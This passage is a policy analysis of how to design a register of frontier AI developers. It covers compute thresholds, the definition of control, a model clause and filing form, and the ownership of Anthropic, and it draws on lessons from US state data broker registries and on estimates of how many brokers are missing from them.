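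"Control" needs a definition too. New York defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by or under common control with another, but doesn't define control. Many AI start-ups have a large technology company as a minority investor, and without a definition it is unclear whether that investor controls them. US banking law treats ownership of 25% of a bank's voting shares as control, and an AI law could use the same threshold.

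A fixed 25% rule would sometimes be too broad. If one investor held 30% of two rival laboratories, the rule would treat the rivals as affiliates and add their compute together. A presumption that the companies can rebut would avoid this, though it would lead to some argument over who really makes the decisions.

### Adding up the training behind a model

Developers often build a new model by taking an existing model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces, and training them further. New York's wording leaves it unclear whether the original training run counts toward a developer's compute total if someone else carried it out. A law could avoid the question by counting every operation that anyone used to produce the weights, from the first run onward. This total might be called the model's lineage compute.

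Distillation is harder for the definition to cover, because a distilled model need not share any of the larger model's weights. New York's abandoned test for distilled models started at $5 million in compute costs, according to JD Supra. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million would buy about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold.

Counting all of the larger model's training would go too far, because a small company that trained on a few thousand chatbot answers would have to count the compute used to train the chatbot. A reasonable compromise is to count the operations used to generate the examples but not those used to train the model that generated them. This rule would still miss some capable distilled models, which the regulator would have to designate individually.

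A developer could also divide its work by model, training five unrelated models with 0.9 × 10^26 operations each. Counting compute by lineage would not catch this developer, since each model has its own lineage. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier test that added up a company's compute spending across its frontier models, but even that test applied only to a company that had trained at least one frontier model. Catching the five-model developer would require a separate threshold for total compute or, again, designation.

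### Attaching the duty to whoever controls the run

A company that wants a model can hire a contractor to train it, and the contractor may rent chips from a cloud company. New York's definition refers to a person who "has trained" a model and "has used" computing power, so each of the three businesses could argue that the definition describes one of the others.

The duty should fall on whoever decides the run's size, data and methods. In the example, that is probably the customer, or the customer and contractor together. The power to stop the run would be a bad test by itself, because the cloud company can also stop it by cutting off a customer that doesn't pay. The EU's definition covers the customer if it sells the model under its own name, but a register of training runs should cover the customer even if it never sells anything.

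The same test works for joint projects. If four companies each contribute 0.3 × 10^26 operations to one model and choose its design together, all four control the run. They need to file only once, but the law should make each one liable if none of them files, so that no company can safely assume a partner has filed.

Control also matters for a model that never leaves the company. New York defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. If deployment triggered registration, the register would therefore miss a model that a developer used only internally or shared with outside testers. New York avoids this gap by using the words "develop" and "operate".

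The EU's AI Act is weaker on models kept for internal use. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, the Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but its rules for general-purpose models apply only when the model is placed on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point. A developer that trained a very large model and kept it for its own researchers would have a good argument that it did not have to notify the Commission.

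Developers could also use state borders to avoid registering. The New York State Senate text applies the RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York, but the filing duty depends on what the developer itself does there. A developer in Texas that sells only to a Texan reseller could say that it deploys nothing in New York, even if the reseller has thousands of customers there. A clause covering any offer made with the developer's permission can prevent this. It can't guarantee that a New York court will have jurisdiction over the developer, as Texas found when it sued Allstate.

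### Letting the regulator update the threshold

Texas took two years to remove one phrase from its data broker law. In that time, the largest AI training runs would grow 25-fold at the recent rate of about fivefold a year.

The text from AGORA requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must apply much the same criteria as the governor's working group, including whether outsiders can verify that the threshold is met, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

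Starting in 2028, New York's office can also recommend amendments in an annual report. The office can write regulations, but the Act gives it no express power to change the threshold or to designate a developer below it.

The European Commission can do both without a new statute. Its powers under the European Union regulation last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can revoke the powers. Either can also block a change by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

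The main objection to such powers is that they create uncertainty. A company may spend $100 million on a training run that it believes is below the threshold, and the regulator may then lower the threshold. An official could also designate a company because the government dislikes it. A law can limit both dangers by confining threshold changes to a stated range, applying them only to later runs, and requiring written reasons for a designation. Registration is a light duty, so a mistaken designation would harm a company far less than a mistaken refusal of a licence.

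### Filing a claimed exemption

Some developers will believe they fall outside the definition, however carefully legislators write it. The law can require these developers to file their reasons, as the EU does when a developer claims an exception for a very powerful model.

The EU AI Act also uses this device for products built with AI. It lists uses that it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A company selling a system for a listed use can decide that its product isn't high-risk, perhaps because it only sorts applications into folders. Under the original Act, the company had to document that judgement and register the system in an EU database before selling it.

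In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration duty as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the Act. Negotiators agreed on the package on 6 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Omnibus approaches the finish line* (2026). The final regulation kept the duty but removed from the form the summary of the company's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The company must still identify which of the Act's conditions it relies on and keep its full assessment, which national authorities can request.

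According to the regulation's preamble, the paperwork should be simplified to keep it proportionate and cheap, because these systems do not pose a significant risk if the company has judged them correctly. The same passage calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The EU's data protection authorities had argued in January 2026 that ending registration would encourage companies to claim the exception when they shouldn't.

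The compromise keeps what an enforcement agency needs most, the name of each company making a claim. It is worse for outsiders, because a journalist or competitor can see that a company relies on, say, the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but not why the company thinks its product qualifies. The saving also looks small, since the company still has to write the full assessment.

There is no evidence yet of how well the device works, because the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk will apply only from 2 December 2027. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has drafted guidelines on classification, which should reduce honest mistakes.

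New York and California use a small version of the same idea in their incident reporting rules. A developer must tell the state if it intends to follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's rule, so officials know that a missing state report is not an oversight.

The duty to file an exemption claim needs to depend on a simpler test than the exemption does. Otherwise, developers that think they are exempt will also think they don't have to file. One option is to require a filing from any unregistered developer that trains a model with more than half the threshold amount of compute. Texas could have done the same for data brokers by asking every company that resold data about more than 50,000 residents to register or explain why not. It would then have seen the "principal source of revenue" argument in the first round of filings.

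A dishonest developer can still file nothing. But if it could have protected itself by filing one page, officials who discover its training run will have less reason to believe it was unsure whether it had to register.

### A model clause

The following clause combines these answers. The figures are illustrative, and "the Office" is the agency that runs the register.

> 1. A person must register with the Office if the person controls a covered training run or if the Office designates the person under paragraph 7.
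> 2. A training run is covered if it produces a general-purpose model with lineage compute above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or if a reasonable developer with the same plans would expect it to do so. A model is general-purpose if its developer could foresee its use for a wide range of tasks.
> 3. Lineage compute means all the operations that anyone has used to train the model and any earlier model whose weights it started from. It includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, repeated or abandoned work, and the generation of training data by another model, but not the training of that other model.
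> 4. A person controls a training run if the person decides its size, data or methods, alone or with others, or has someone else carry it out on the person's behalf. Supplying chips, money or staff does not by itself give a person control.
> 5. The Office must treat a company and its affiliates as one person, and do the same for people who control a run together. One of them may file for all. If nobody files, each is liable. A person who owns 25% of a company's voting shares is presumed to control it, but the company may rebut this.
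> 6. The duty applies if any part of the training takes place in the state, if the company's staff use the model there, or if anyone offers the model there with the company's permission. It applies even if nobody outside the company uses the model.
> 7. The Office may designate a developer whose model it finds to be about as capable as those of registered developers. It must give written reasons and allow 30 days for a reply. No penalty applies to the period before the designation.
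> 8. The Office may change the figure in paragraph 2 once a year, after public comment, to any figure from 10^25 to 10^27. A new figure applies only to runs that begin at least six months later.
> 9. A person who has contributed less than a tenth of the figure in paragraph 2 to a model's lineage compute does not have to register for that model. A university, or a person whose annual revenue with affiliates is below $500 million, may use a short form.
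> 10. A person who controls a run with lineage compute above half the figure in paragraph 2 but does not register must file a one-page claim explaining why, unless paragraph 9 excuses the person. A person who files an honest and complete claim owes no penalty for the period before the Office rejects it.
> 11. Registration does not by itself make a person subject to any other duty under this Act.

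Northlight's three subsidiaries would count as one person under paragraph 5. Their model's lineage compute is 1.5 × 10^26, so any of them could file for the group, and all three would be liable if none filed.

| Text | Who would have to act for Northlight's model |
|---|---|
| New York, read literally | Nobody |
| New York, treating the group as one person | The group, though the Act does not specify which company files |
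| California | Probably nobody, unless the state can combine the companies (there is no register) |
| EU | Northlight Sales, if it sells the model under its own name |
| Model clause | Northlight, through any of its companies |

The clause would also work if Base and Tuning had different owners, because officials would know about both stages. Base's model would be below the threshold but above half of it, so Base would file a one-page claim. Tuning would register, because its run brought the total to 1.5 × 10^26 and contributed much more than a tenth of the threshold.

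The clause would not stop a developer from undercounting its operations or hiding a run. To prevent this, the regulator needs information from someone else, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips.

### What a broad clause would cost

A threshold based on lineage compute could most burden people who modify other developers' models. If a freely downloadable model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, every modified version would have lineage compute above the threshold. A student who adjusted the model over a weekend would control a covered training run. Popular open models have thousands of modified versions, and listing them all would make the important entries hard to find.

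Paragraph 9 prevents this by excusing anyone who contributed less than 10^25 operations. That much training costs about $14 million by the earlier estimate, more than a student or most small companies could afford. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

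A proportional test suits the EU's heavier duties, but it would be weak for a register. If the original model took 10^27 operations to train, a company could spend more than $400 million on another 3 × 10^26 without becoming the provider. A fixed threshold is also easier to apply, because a company knows how much computing it did even when the original developer has kept its total secret.

A drawback of the fixed figure is that someone could make an existing model more dangerous without having to register, either by spending a few million dollars on reinforcement learning or by removing the model's safety training for much less. The original developer would still be on the register, and the Office could designate the new developer if it found out about the change. A threshold low enough to catch every harmful modification would also require filings for an enormous number of harmless ones.

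Some companies that contribute more than 10^25 operations would not know the lineage total. They should be able to rely on a written statement from the original developer, unless they have reason to doubt it. This can spread one company's mistake to another, as it could with New Jersey's data collectors, but the alternative is to fine a company for a figure it had no way to check.

Universities rarely come near these thresholds on their own and are more likely to reach them in a joint project with a company that supplies the chips. New York's research exemption applies only within the state, so Stanford would not qualify, and its revenue is well above $500 million. Under the model clause, a university would file a short form with its name, a contact, the original model if there was one, and a rough compute figure. Its corporate partner would not gain an exemption by working with it.

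In the findings of the text from AGORA, California's legislature warns against "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also accepts that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. A short registration form would address both concerns, because it would take a developer perhaps a day to complete and the state would know whom to contact if the risk grew.

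Filling in the form would be the smaller part of a company's burden. In New York, a company that meets the definition for the list must also publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and share the cost of the office. Paragraph 11 therefore separates the register from these other duties. Without it, making the list more complete would also mean imposing those duties on more companies, and start-ups would have good reason to oppose both.

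Developers would also need protection for honest errors in counting compute. New York and California already excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The same defence could cover a compute estimate if the developer followed the Office's published method and kept its records. It should not cover a developer that never made an estimate, since that would reward developers for not checking whether they had to register.

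## Deciding what is filed, when, and who can see it

New York's disclosure statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could count its training compute accurately and never report the figure to the state. Data broker registries started with forms about as short, but California's form now has 24 items.

### What California added to a name and address

A name, an address and a contact are enough for a resident to write to a broker or for a lawyer to serve papers on it, but they are little help to someone trying to work out which of the more than 580 listed brokers sell location data.

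The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025) made the form much longer. Brokers already had to state whether they collected data about minors, precise locations or reproductive health. They must now do the same for account passwords, government identity numbers, immigration status, union membership, sexual orientation, gender identity and biometric data such as fingerprints.

The new form also requires a broker to state whether, in the past year, it sold data to, or shared it with, a foreign actor, the federal government, another state's government, law enforcement (unless under a subpoena or court order) or a developer of generative AI. "Foreign actor" means the government of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or a company based or organised in one of those countries. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a committee added the questions about buyers to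 increase transparency.

A union member can now find out which brokers collect membership data. But nearly all the new answers are yes or no, so they don't show scale. A broker that sold 500 names to an AI company gives the same answer as one that sold records on every adult in the state, and neither has to name the buyer. A form for AI developers should require figures or ranges, since asking only whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations would not distinguish a run just above the threshold from one 50 times larger.

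### When a filing is wrong

A longer form gives brokers more chances to make mistakes. On 3 September 2026, CalPrivacy announced an advisory on these errors. Its *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) notes that the agency had already brought several cases over reporting errors and invites consumers to report any they find.

Under the advisory, a broker owes $200 for each day that wrong information stays in the registry, whether the error was deliberate or an honest mistake. A wrong answer filed on 31 January and still there on the day of the announcement would have cost about $43,000.

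The law has no separate fine for inaccuracy. CalPrivacy relies on the daily fine for a broker that "fails to register as required by this section", reasoning that a registration with a wrong answer is not the one the law requires. The agency's regulations, which demand "only true and correct responses", support this reading. A broker could still argue in court that it did register, and the advisory is not binding law.

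A careful broker could easily file a wrong answer in the situations the advisory describes. In one, a company that sells sales leads starts recording whether people have passports and which country issued them, and takes on foreign tourism bureaus as clients. The form covers passport numbers, so the company might honestly answer that it collects none. It also has to notice that a Chinese government bureau is a foreign actor and a French one is not. In another, a start-up "designing the fastest chatbot on the market" wants location data for a retail tool, and the seller has to decide whether the start-up is a developer of generative AI. CalPrivacy lists the questions these companies should ask themselves but does not answer them. If it is going to fine companies for honest mistakes, it should publish the answers.

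Starting in January 2027, Vermont's amended law expressly penalizes incorrect or incomplete filings. According to the Vermont General Assembly text, a broker that files "materially incorrect information" owes $25,000, plus $1,000 a day if it has not corrected the entry within 30 days of learning about the error. A broker that omits required information gets the same 30 days to supply it and then owes $1,000 a day, but no flat penalty.

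Vermont's flat penalty could discourage brokers from checking their own entries. A broker that finds a material error a week after filing owes Vermont $25,000 even if it corrects the entry the same day. In California it would owe $1,400, because the fine is $200 a day and stops when the broker corrects the entry. At that rate, the fine takes 125 days to reach $25,000. A Vermont broker that is unsure of an answer may also be better off leaving it blank for a few weeks than guessing.

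An AI register could excuse honest errors in compute totals as described above, if developers report their method along with the total. For other mistakes, a daily fine starting 30 days after the developer learns of the error would encourage quick correction. A developer that knowingly files a false answer should owe the fine from the first day.

### Registering after the fact

In California, brokers register each January for the previous year, and Vermont has had the same rule. David Hall, who directs the Vermont division that runs the registry, told a January 2026 hearing of the Vermont House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development (2026) that under that rule his office could be eleven months late in finding out that a company had become a broker. He supported a proposal for brokers to register within 30 days of becoming brokers and then each July.

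The delay could be longer than Hall suggested. A company that became a broker on 1 January had until 31 January of the following year to register, nearly 13 months later. The legislature adopted the change he supported. From 1 January 2027, a new broker must register within 30 days of meeting the definition and then by 1 July each year.

The 30-day rule requires a company to notice when it first becomes a broker, whereas the old rule let it wait and review a whole year's sales. The 30-day rule would also work badly with a definition based on annual figures, such as the revenue tests in Texas.

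Under annual registration, a true answer can also become misleading. A broker might correctly state in January 2027 that it sold nothing to a foreign actor in the past year, then start selling to one in February. The annual filing that covers that sale isn't due until January 2028.

### When an AI developer should file

The earlier example was a 90-day run on 50,000 chips, which uses about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the run starts on 1 March 2027 and the developer releases the model on 1 September, California's rule for data brokers would give the developer until 31 January 2028 to register, 11 months after the run began and five months after the release. Under Vermont's new rule, the deadline would be 31 March 2027, a third of the way through the run.

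| Time of filing | What the developer can report | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, chips, data centre and security | Compare the plan with the data centre's records, and ask about security before there is a model to steal |
| During training | Operations so far, and early test results | Notice a run that has outgrown its plan |
| Before release | Final compute and full test results | Question the results, or alert other agencies, before customers have the model |
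| After a material change | New owners, further training or a new contact | Keep the entry current and reach the right person in an emergency |

Filing before training gives officials the most time. Someone could steal a model as soon as the developer saves the first useful copy, so security questions are best settled before then. But plans change, and nobody knows before training exactly what the model will be able to do.

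Reports during training are mostly a way to check that a run is following its plan. If a developer planned a run of 0.6 × 10^26 operations and has already used 0.9 × 10^26, officials would want to know before the run passes the threshold. Routine monthly reports would create a lot of paperwork about runs that are going as expected, so it would be less work to require a report only when a run exceeds its planned compute by, say, half.

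By the time of release, the developer knows the final compute and has tested the model. McKernon and colleagues chose this point for their proposed register. It is a good time to examine test results because the developer can still delay the release, but filing at release would miss models kept for internal use.

A duty to report material changes would cover later training and changes of ownership. Developers would judge what is material, so the law should give examples. Under the twice-yearly check that McKernon and colleagues propose, developers would have to confirm their entries, so officials could tell an unchanged entry from a forgotten one.

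None of these filings would let the office stop a run or a release, but early filing gives officials time to ask questions or contact an agency that can act.

### New York's fields and two-year renewal

New York requires a large developer to file before training, but the New York State Senate text lists no field about models or training runs. The form will give officials the company's name and three people to contact, but no notice that a run is about to start.

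The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or there is a "material change to the information reported". Training a model ten times larger than the developer's last one would not by itself require a renewal, because it doesn't change any of the listed information. The section doesn't specify how many days a developer has to file after a change.

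DIGIT, the state's AI office, could fix much of this without a new statute, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". If DIGIT added a field for each frontier model and its approximate compute, a new model would be a material change that requires the developer to update its statement.

### Who controls Anthropic?

New York also requires developers to identify their owners. A private developer, or one with a private parent, must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer, and former 5% owners from the past five years. (A beneficial owner is whoever benefits from or controls the shares, even if they are in someone else's name.) If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, it must list only those who own at least 50%.

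The 50% rule works for a subsidiary such as Google, which would have to name its parent, Alphabet. It is much less useful for a listed company with no parent, as Anthropic's recent move to the stock market illustrates.

On 20 November, six weeks before New York's rule takes effect, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its public offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to go public, describes several classes of shares with different powers. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a different share that lets it elect a majority of the board.

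The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4%, and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% without affecting the Class F share.

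Amazon and Google, the largest outside holders, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, all or mostly in shares that have no general vote, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Holder | Economic stake | Votes | On the list if Anthropic were private (5% rule) | On the list now that it is public (50% rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | No general vote on its Class N shares | Yes | No |
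| Google | 13.4% | No general vote on its Class N shares | Yes | No |
| The founders' company | None | 50.1% of the general vote | Only if votes count | Only if votes count |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | Probably not | Probably not |

Anthropic's list contains the founders' company if "interest" in New York's statute means a share of the company's votes, but is empty if it means a share of the company's value. US securities rules treat the power to vote shares as a form of beneficial ownership, which favours the votes reading, but the statute does not refer to those rules. The trust that chooses most of the directors is probably missing from the list on either reading.

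The renewal rule could fail here too. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain at their company for 90 days. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, even though nobody had sold shares. If Anthropic's list was already empty, it would stay empty, and the company would have no change to report.

The best defence of the 50% rule is that listed companies already publish this information, as Anthropic did, so New York's officials can look it up. But an empty list on the state's form could mislead anyone who took it as a complete answer. Anthropic's structure is an elaborate version of a common one. Lichtenberg reported that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

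A better form would require the developer to name anyone who can elect or remove most of its directors, anyone who casts more than half the votes on general matters, and its largest economic owners. The developer may have to list several names. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, for example, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

Even this would not capture every kind of influence. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights, for instance over when it can draw on their financing, although he found no sign that they had used these rights to pressure the company. Officials can check a developer's compute figures with its chip suppliers, so the form should name them, but it doesn't need to cover every contract.

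### Who can read the register

Texas shows its full list of data brokers, while Oregon requires visitors to search. Searching works well for checking a particular company, but people need a broker registry mainly because they don't know the companies' names.

Vermont's website had the same problem. Hall told legislators that visitors had to know a broker's name to use the search page, although they could download the whole list as a separate file. He was already changing the page. The 2026 amendment requires a downloadable spreadsheet of all registered brokers and everything they filed.

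A full list also lets outsiders see who is missing. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were able to compare the states' registries in 2025 only because they could obtain the names in bulk. New York's list of AI developers will be short enough to read in a minute, so a journalist who knows the industry may notice a missing company.

New York's published list must leave out developers' contact details, but the section doesn't specify whether the list will name the developers' owners. Since the legislature expressly excluded only the contact details, DIGIT could probably publish the rest of each filing, but it may not have to.

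### What to keep confidential

There are good reasons to keep some technical details from the public. A description of a developer's security could help a thief, and an exact compute figure could help a competitor work out how the developer trained its model. McKernon and colleagues propose collecting both, along with the model's size, training data and architecture, in a register that is "pragmatically confidential and secure".

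People outside the agency cannot correct entries they cannot see, so CalPrivacy's invitation to report errors is useful only for the public fields. If all the technical information is secret, officials must either check it against another source or trust the developer.

For models on sale, publishing compute in broad bands would be a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can already make rough estimates from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did, so a band such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 would give competitors little new information. The office should wait before publishing anything about an unreleased model, because even the fact that a run has started could be valuable to a competitor.

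Secret files are also a target for theft. The office can reduce this risk by collecting less. It could record which security standard a developer follows and when an outside auditor last checked compliance. If it has doubts, it could read the full audit at the developer's premises.

The law must also clearly define "confidential". California keeps three of the items brokers report off CalPrivacy's website: whether a broker collects ordinary details such as names and email addresses, whether it collects device or vehicle identification numbers, and the most common kinds of data held by brokers that do not collect those details. The statute prohibits only publication on the website, so it is unclear whether someone could get the answers through a public records request. Vermont will ask brokers nearly identical questions and publish all the answers. If New York kept a compute figure secret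 and another state published it, New York's rule would not protect the figure, so states with AI registers should agree on which fields are confidential and exempt them from public records laws.

### A model form

This form fits the model clause set out earlier. A developer would file the company fields and the plan before its first covered run starts, then add the results when training ends, before release or first internal use. It would report any change within 30 days and confirm the whole entry every six months. If a run exceeded its planned compute by 50%, the developer would have to update the plan immediately.

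"Public after a delay" means the office publishes the field when the developer releases the model, or a year after training ends if that comes first. Confidential fields would be exempt from public records requests. Universities and companies that qualify for the short form would fill in only fields 1, 3, 7 and 9, with a rough figure for compute.

Field 7 includes the numbers of parameters and training tokens so that officials can recalculate the compute with the six-operations rule. The form leaves out the model's architecture and the sources of its training data because officials can identify a developer and check its compute without them.

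| Field | When the developer files it | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company name, trading names and affiliates involved in training | Before the first run | Public |
| 2. Main address and website | Before the first run | Public |
| 3. Two contacts, at least one available at any hour | Before the first run | Confidential |
| 4. Anyone who can elect or remove most directors, or cast more than half the general votes | Before the first run | Public |
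| 5. Anyone with at least 5% of the votes or economic value | Before the first run | Public |
| 6. Planned start and end of the run | Before each run | Confidential |
| 7. Compute, with the method, parameters and training tokens | Planned figures before each run, final figures afterwards | Confidential |
| 8. Compute band, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 | After each run | Public after a delay |
| 9. Name of the model, and of any earlier model it started from | After each run | Public after a delay |
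| 10. Number and type of chips, and the owner and location of each data centre | Before each run | Confidential |
| 11. Security standard, and date of the last outside audit | Before each run | Confidential |
| 12. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Before release or first internal use | Confidential |
| 13. Links to the published safety framework and transparency report | Before release | Public |
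| 14. Whether the model is in internal use, on release or withdrawn | At each change | Public after a delay |
| 15. Date on which the developer last confirmed the entry | Every six months | Public |

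## Estimating how many firms are missing and finding them

A well-designed form doesn't help if a company never files it. An agency can't tell from its own registry how many companies failed to file, so it needs a second list for comparison. For data brokers, the obvious choice is another state's registry. In 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compared the registries of all four states that then had one.

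### Merging the registries

Between 4 and 8 April 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and EFF copied the registries of California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont, along with the older list that California's attorney general kept before CalPrivacy took over. Their *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), which they sent to each state in a separate version, explains how they merged the lists. A program compared business names, email domains and web domains to find entries for the same broker, and the groups then checked the missing names by hand. Related businesses count as one broker, so BoardEx and Wealth-X share an entry under the name Altrata.

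The merged list contained 750 brokers that had registered at least once in at least one state. EFF gave the number missing from each registry:

| State | Brokers on its registry | Brokers missing | Share of the 750 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 459 | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 441 | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 226 | 524 | 70% |

### Why these are not rates of lawbreaking

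Some of the missing brokers are not legally required to register, because the states define data brokers differently. Vermont's registry, for instance, includes many credit bureaus and background-check companies that the other three states exempt.

Others may no longer be data brokers. The 291 names missing from California's registry fall into three groups, according to where else they appeared:

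- 37 were on the Texas or Oregon registry. Both registries opened in 2024, so they contain few old entries.
- 150 were on Vermont's registry but not on those two. Vermont's list goes back to 2019 and includes expired registrations.
- 104 were only on California's own old list, from 2020 to 2023.

The 37 have the most to explain, because they had recently told another state that they were data brokers. Many of the 104 may have closed, merged or stopped selling data. A name change can also make a registered firm look missing. The 104 include X-Mode Social, a location data broker whose successor is called Outlogic. If Outlogic had registered in California and the program had not connected the two names, the study would have counted one business as both registered and missing.

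Old entries distort the other states' figures too. Texas's figure of 524 is too high because the state deletes expired registrations, so a single year of its registry is compared with several years of other states' records. Vermont's figure of 309 is too low because a broker that registered there in 2019 and never renewed still counts as registered.

In *H.211 Rep. Priestley Bill Reporter Intro*, Priestley (2026), a Vermont legislator, tried to correct for this, telling colleagues that Vermont had 292 registered brokers on 8 April 2026 and that "just over 450" were potentially missing. That figure is roughly 750 minus 292, so it includes every broker that has left the business since 2019. A safer minimum comes from California, which had 567 registered brokers in March 2026. Even if those included all 292 of Vermont's, the other 275 were not registered in Vermont. Some of those 275 may hold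 no data on Vermonters, though most brokers operate nationally.

The study also contained at least one clear error. The letter to Vermont listed a broker called InfoPay as missing, but InfoPay had registered there on 13 January 2025. EFF published a correction explaining that the registration did not appear in the data the groups had copied in April.

Most importantly, the study omits brokers that have never registered anywhere. They aren't among the 750, so they aren't counted in any of the shares. The study therefore probably overstates lawbreaking among the brokers it lists while missing the worst offenders.

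### Registry totals before and since

The gaps have changed since April 2025, because some of the registries have grown.

| Date | California | Vermont | Texas | Oregon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 432 | 243 | – | – | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse |
| December 2024 | 519 | 467 | 217 | 206 | The Record |
| April 2025 | 459 | 441 | 226 | 275 | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and EFF |
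| March and April 2026 | 567 | 292 | – | – | Priestley |
| Summer 2026 | Over 580 | – | 419 | – | Rosemblat; Trojahn |

The December 2024 row comes from The Record's *Texas hits data brokers for not registering, underscoring a larger privacy problem*. Vermont's apparent fall to 292 probably reflects a change in counting, since Priestley seems to have left out expired registrations. California's dip in April 2025 probably occurred because some brokers were late to renew. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, California had 522 registrations by the time the study came out in June.

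In Texas, 419 brokers had registered by 13 August 2026, according to Trojahn (2026), an analyst at the non-profit Texas Appleseed. If all of them were among the study's 750, the share missing from the Texas registry would have fallen from 70% to 44%. Texas widened its definition of a data broker in September 2025 and was also pursuing unregistered brokers, so how much each contributed to the growth is hard to tell.

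### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then making a second catch. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The same method works with two registries:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both

According to an earlier study by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 297 brokers were registered only in California, 108 only in Vermont and 135 in both in July 2021. That made 432 in California and 243 in Vermont. California's list included 56% of Vermont's brokers (135 of 243). If it also included 56% of all brokers, there would have been about 778 in total (432 × 243 ÷ 135). The two lists together covered 540, so about 238 brokers would have been on neither.

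The 2025 study allows three more estimates. Texas's registry had 226 brokers, and 22 of them were among the 291 missing from California's, so 204 were on both. The same subtraction gives the overlap with California for Oregon and Vermont.

| Lists compared | Size of each | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Texas | 459 and 226 | 204 | 509 |
| California and Oregon | 459 and 275 | 247 | 511 |
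| California and Vermont | 459 and 441 | 271 | 747 |

All three estimates are below the 750 brokers already on the merged list, partly because the list includes brokers that have closed. But the Texas estimate of 509 is too low even without those. California and Texas together had 481 brokers, which leaves only 28 on neither list. Oregon's registry contained 15 such brokers, and Vermont's contained many more.

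The method goes wrong because it assumes that a broker on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, a company with a careful lawyer registers everywhere, while a careless company may not register at all. Suppose there are 1,000 brokers. Half are careful and have an 80% chance of registering in each state, and the other half have a 10% chance. Each state's list would have about 450 names, and about 325 would be on both. The formula would estimate a total of 623, missing more than a third of the brokers.

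Other broken assumptions push the estimate up or down:

| Problem | Number on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies register everywhere | Too high | Too low |
| A state uses another state's list to find its own missing brokers | Too high | Too low |
| Some companies would never register anywhere | Unaffected | Too low |
| One list includes companies that have closed | Too low for the size of that list | Too high |
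| Each state covers companies that the other exempts | Too low for the size of the lists | Too high |
| The program fails to match two names for one company | Too low | Too high |

Vermont's expired entries explain much of the difference between 747 and the other two estimates. If, say, 120 of Vermont's 441 brokers had closed and were on no current list, removing them would lower that estimate to 544. Correcting the InfoPay error by adding InfoPay to Vermont's list changes the estimate by only one.

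The Texas and Oregon estimates are best read as rough minimums for the number of brokers willing to register somewhere. They are almost no help in estimating how many brokers are unwilling to register anywhere.

### The figure of 8,600

Priestley also cited a much larger count: Obscure IQ, a private company, tracks up to 8,600 data brokers internationally, more than eleven times the 750 in the 2025 study. That count can include brokers that have never held Americans' data, and it need not follow any state's definition of a data broker, so it cannot show that thousands of brokers are breaking state law.

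A state could get a better estimate by checking a random sample from a list like this. Suppose it investigated 200 of the 8,600 and found that 30 met its definition of a data broker. That would suggest a total of about 1,300, with a margin of error of roughly 400. If 12 of the 30 were registered, the registry would be about 40% complete. These numbers are invented, but a check of this size would be manageable. The estimate would cover brokers that had never registered anywhere, but not those missing from the tracker's list.

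Michael Macko, head of enforcement at California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, told its board on 1 May 2026 that his team was trying to measure how many data brokers were missing from the registry. He was "not convinced that we have all of the data brokers in the registry", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026).

### How states find unregistered brokers

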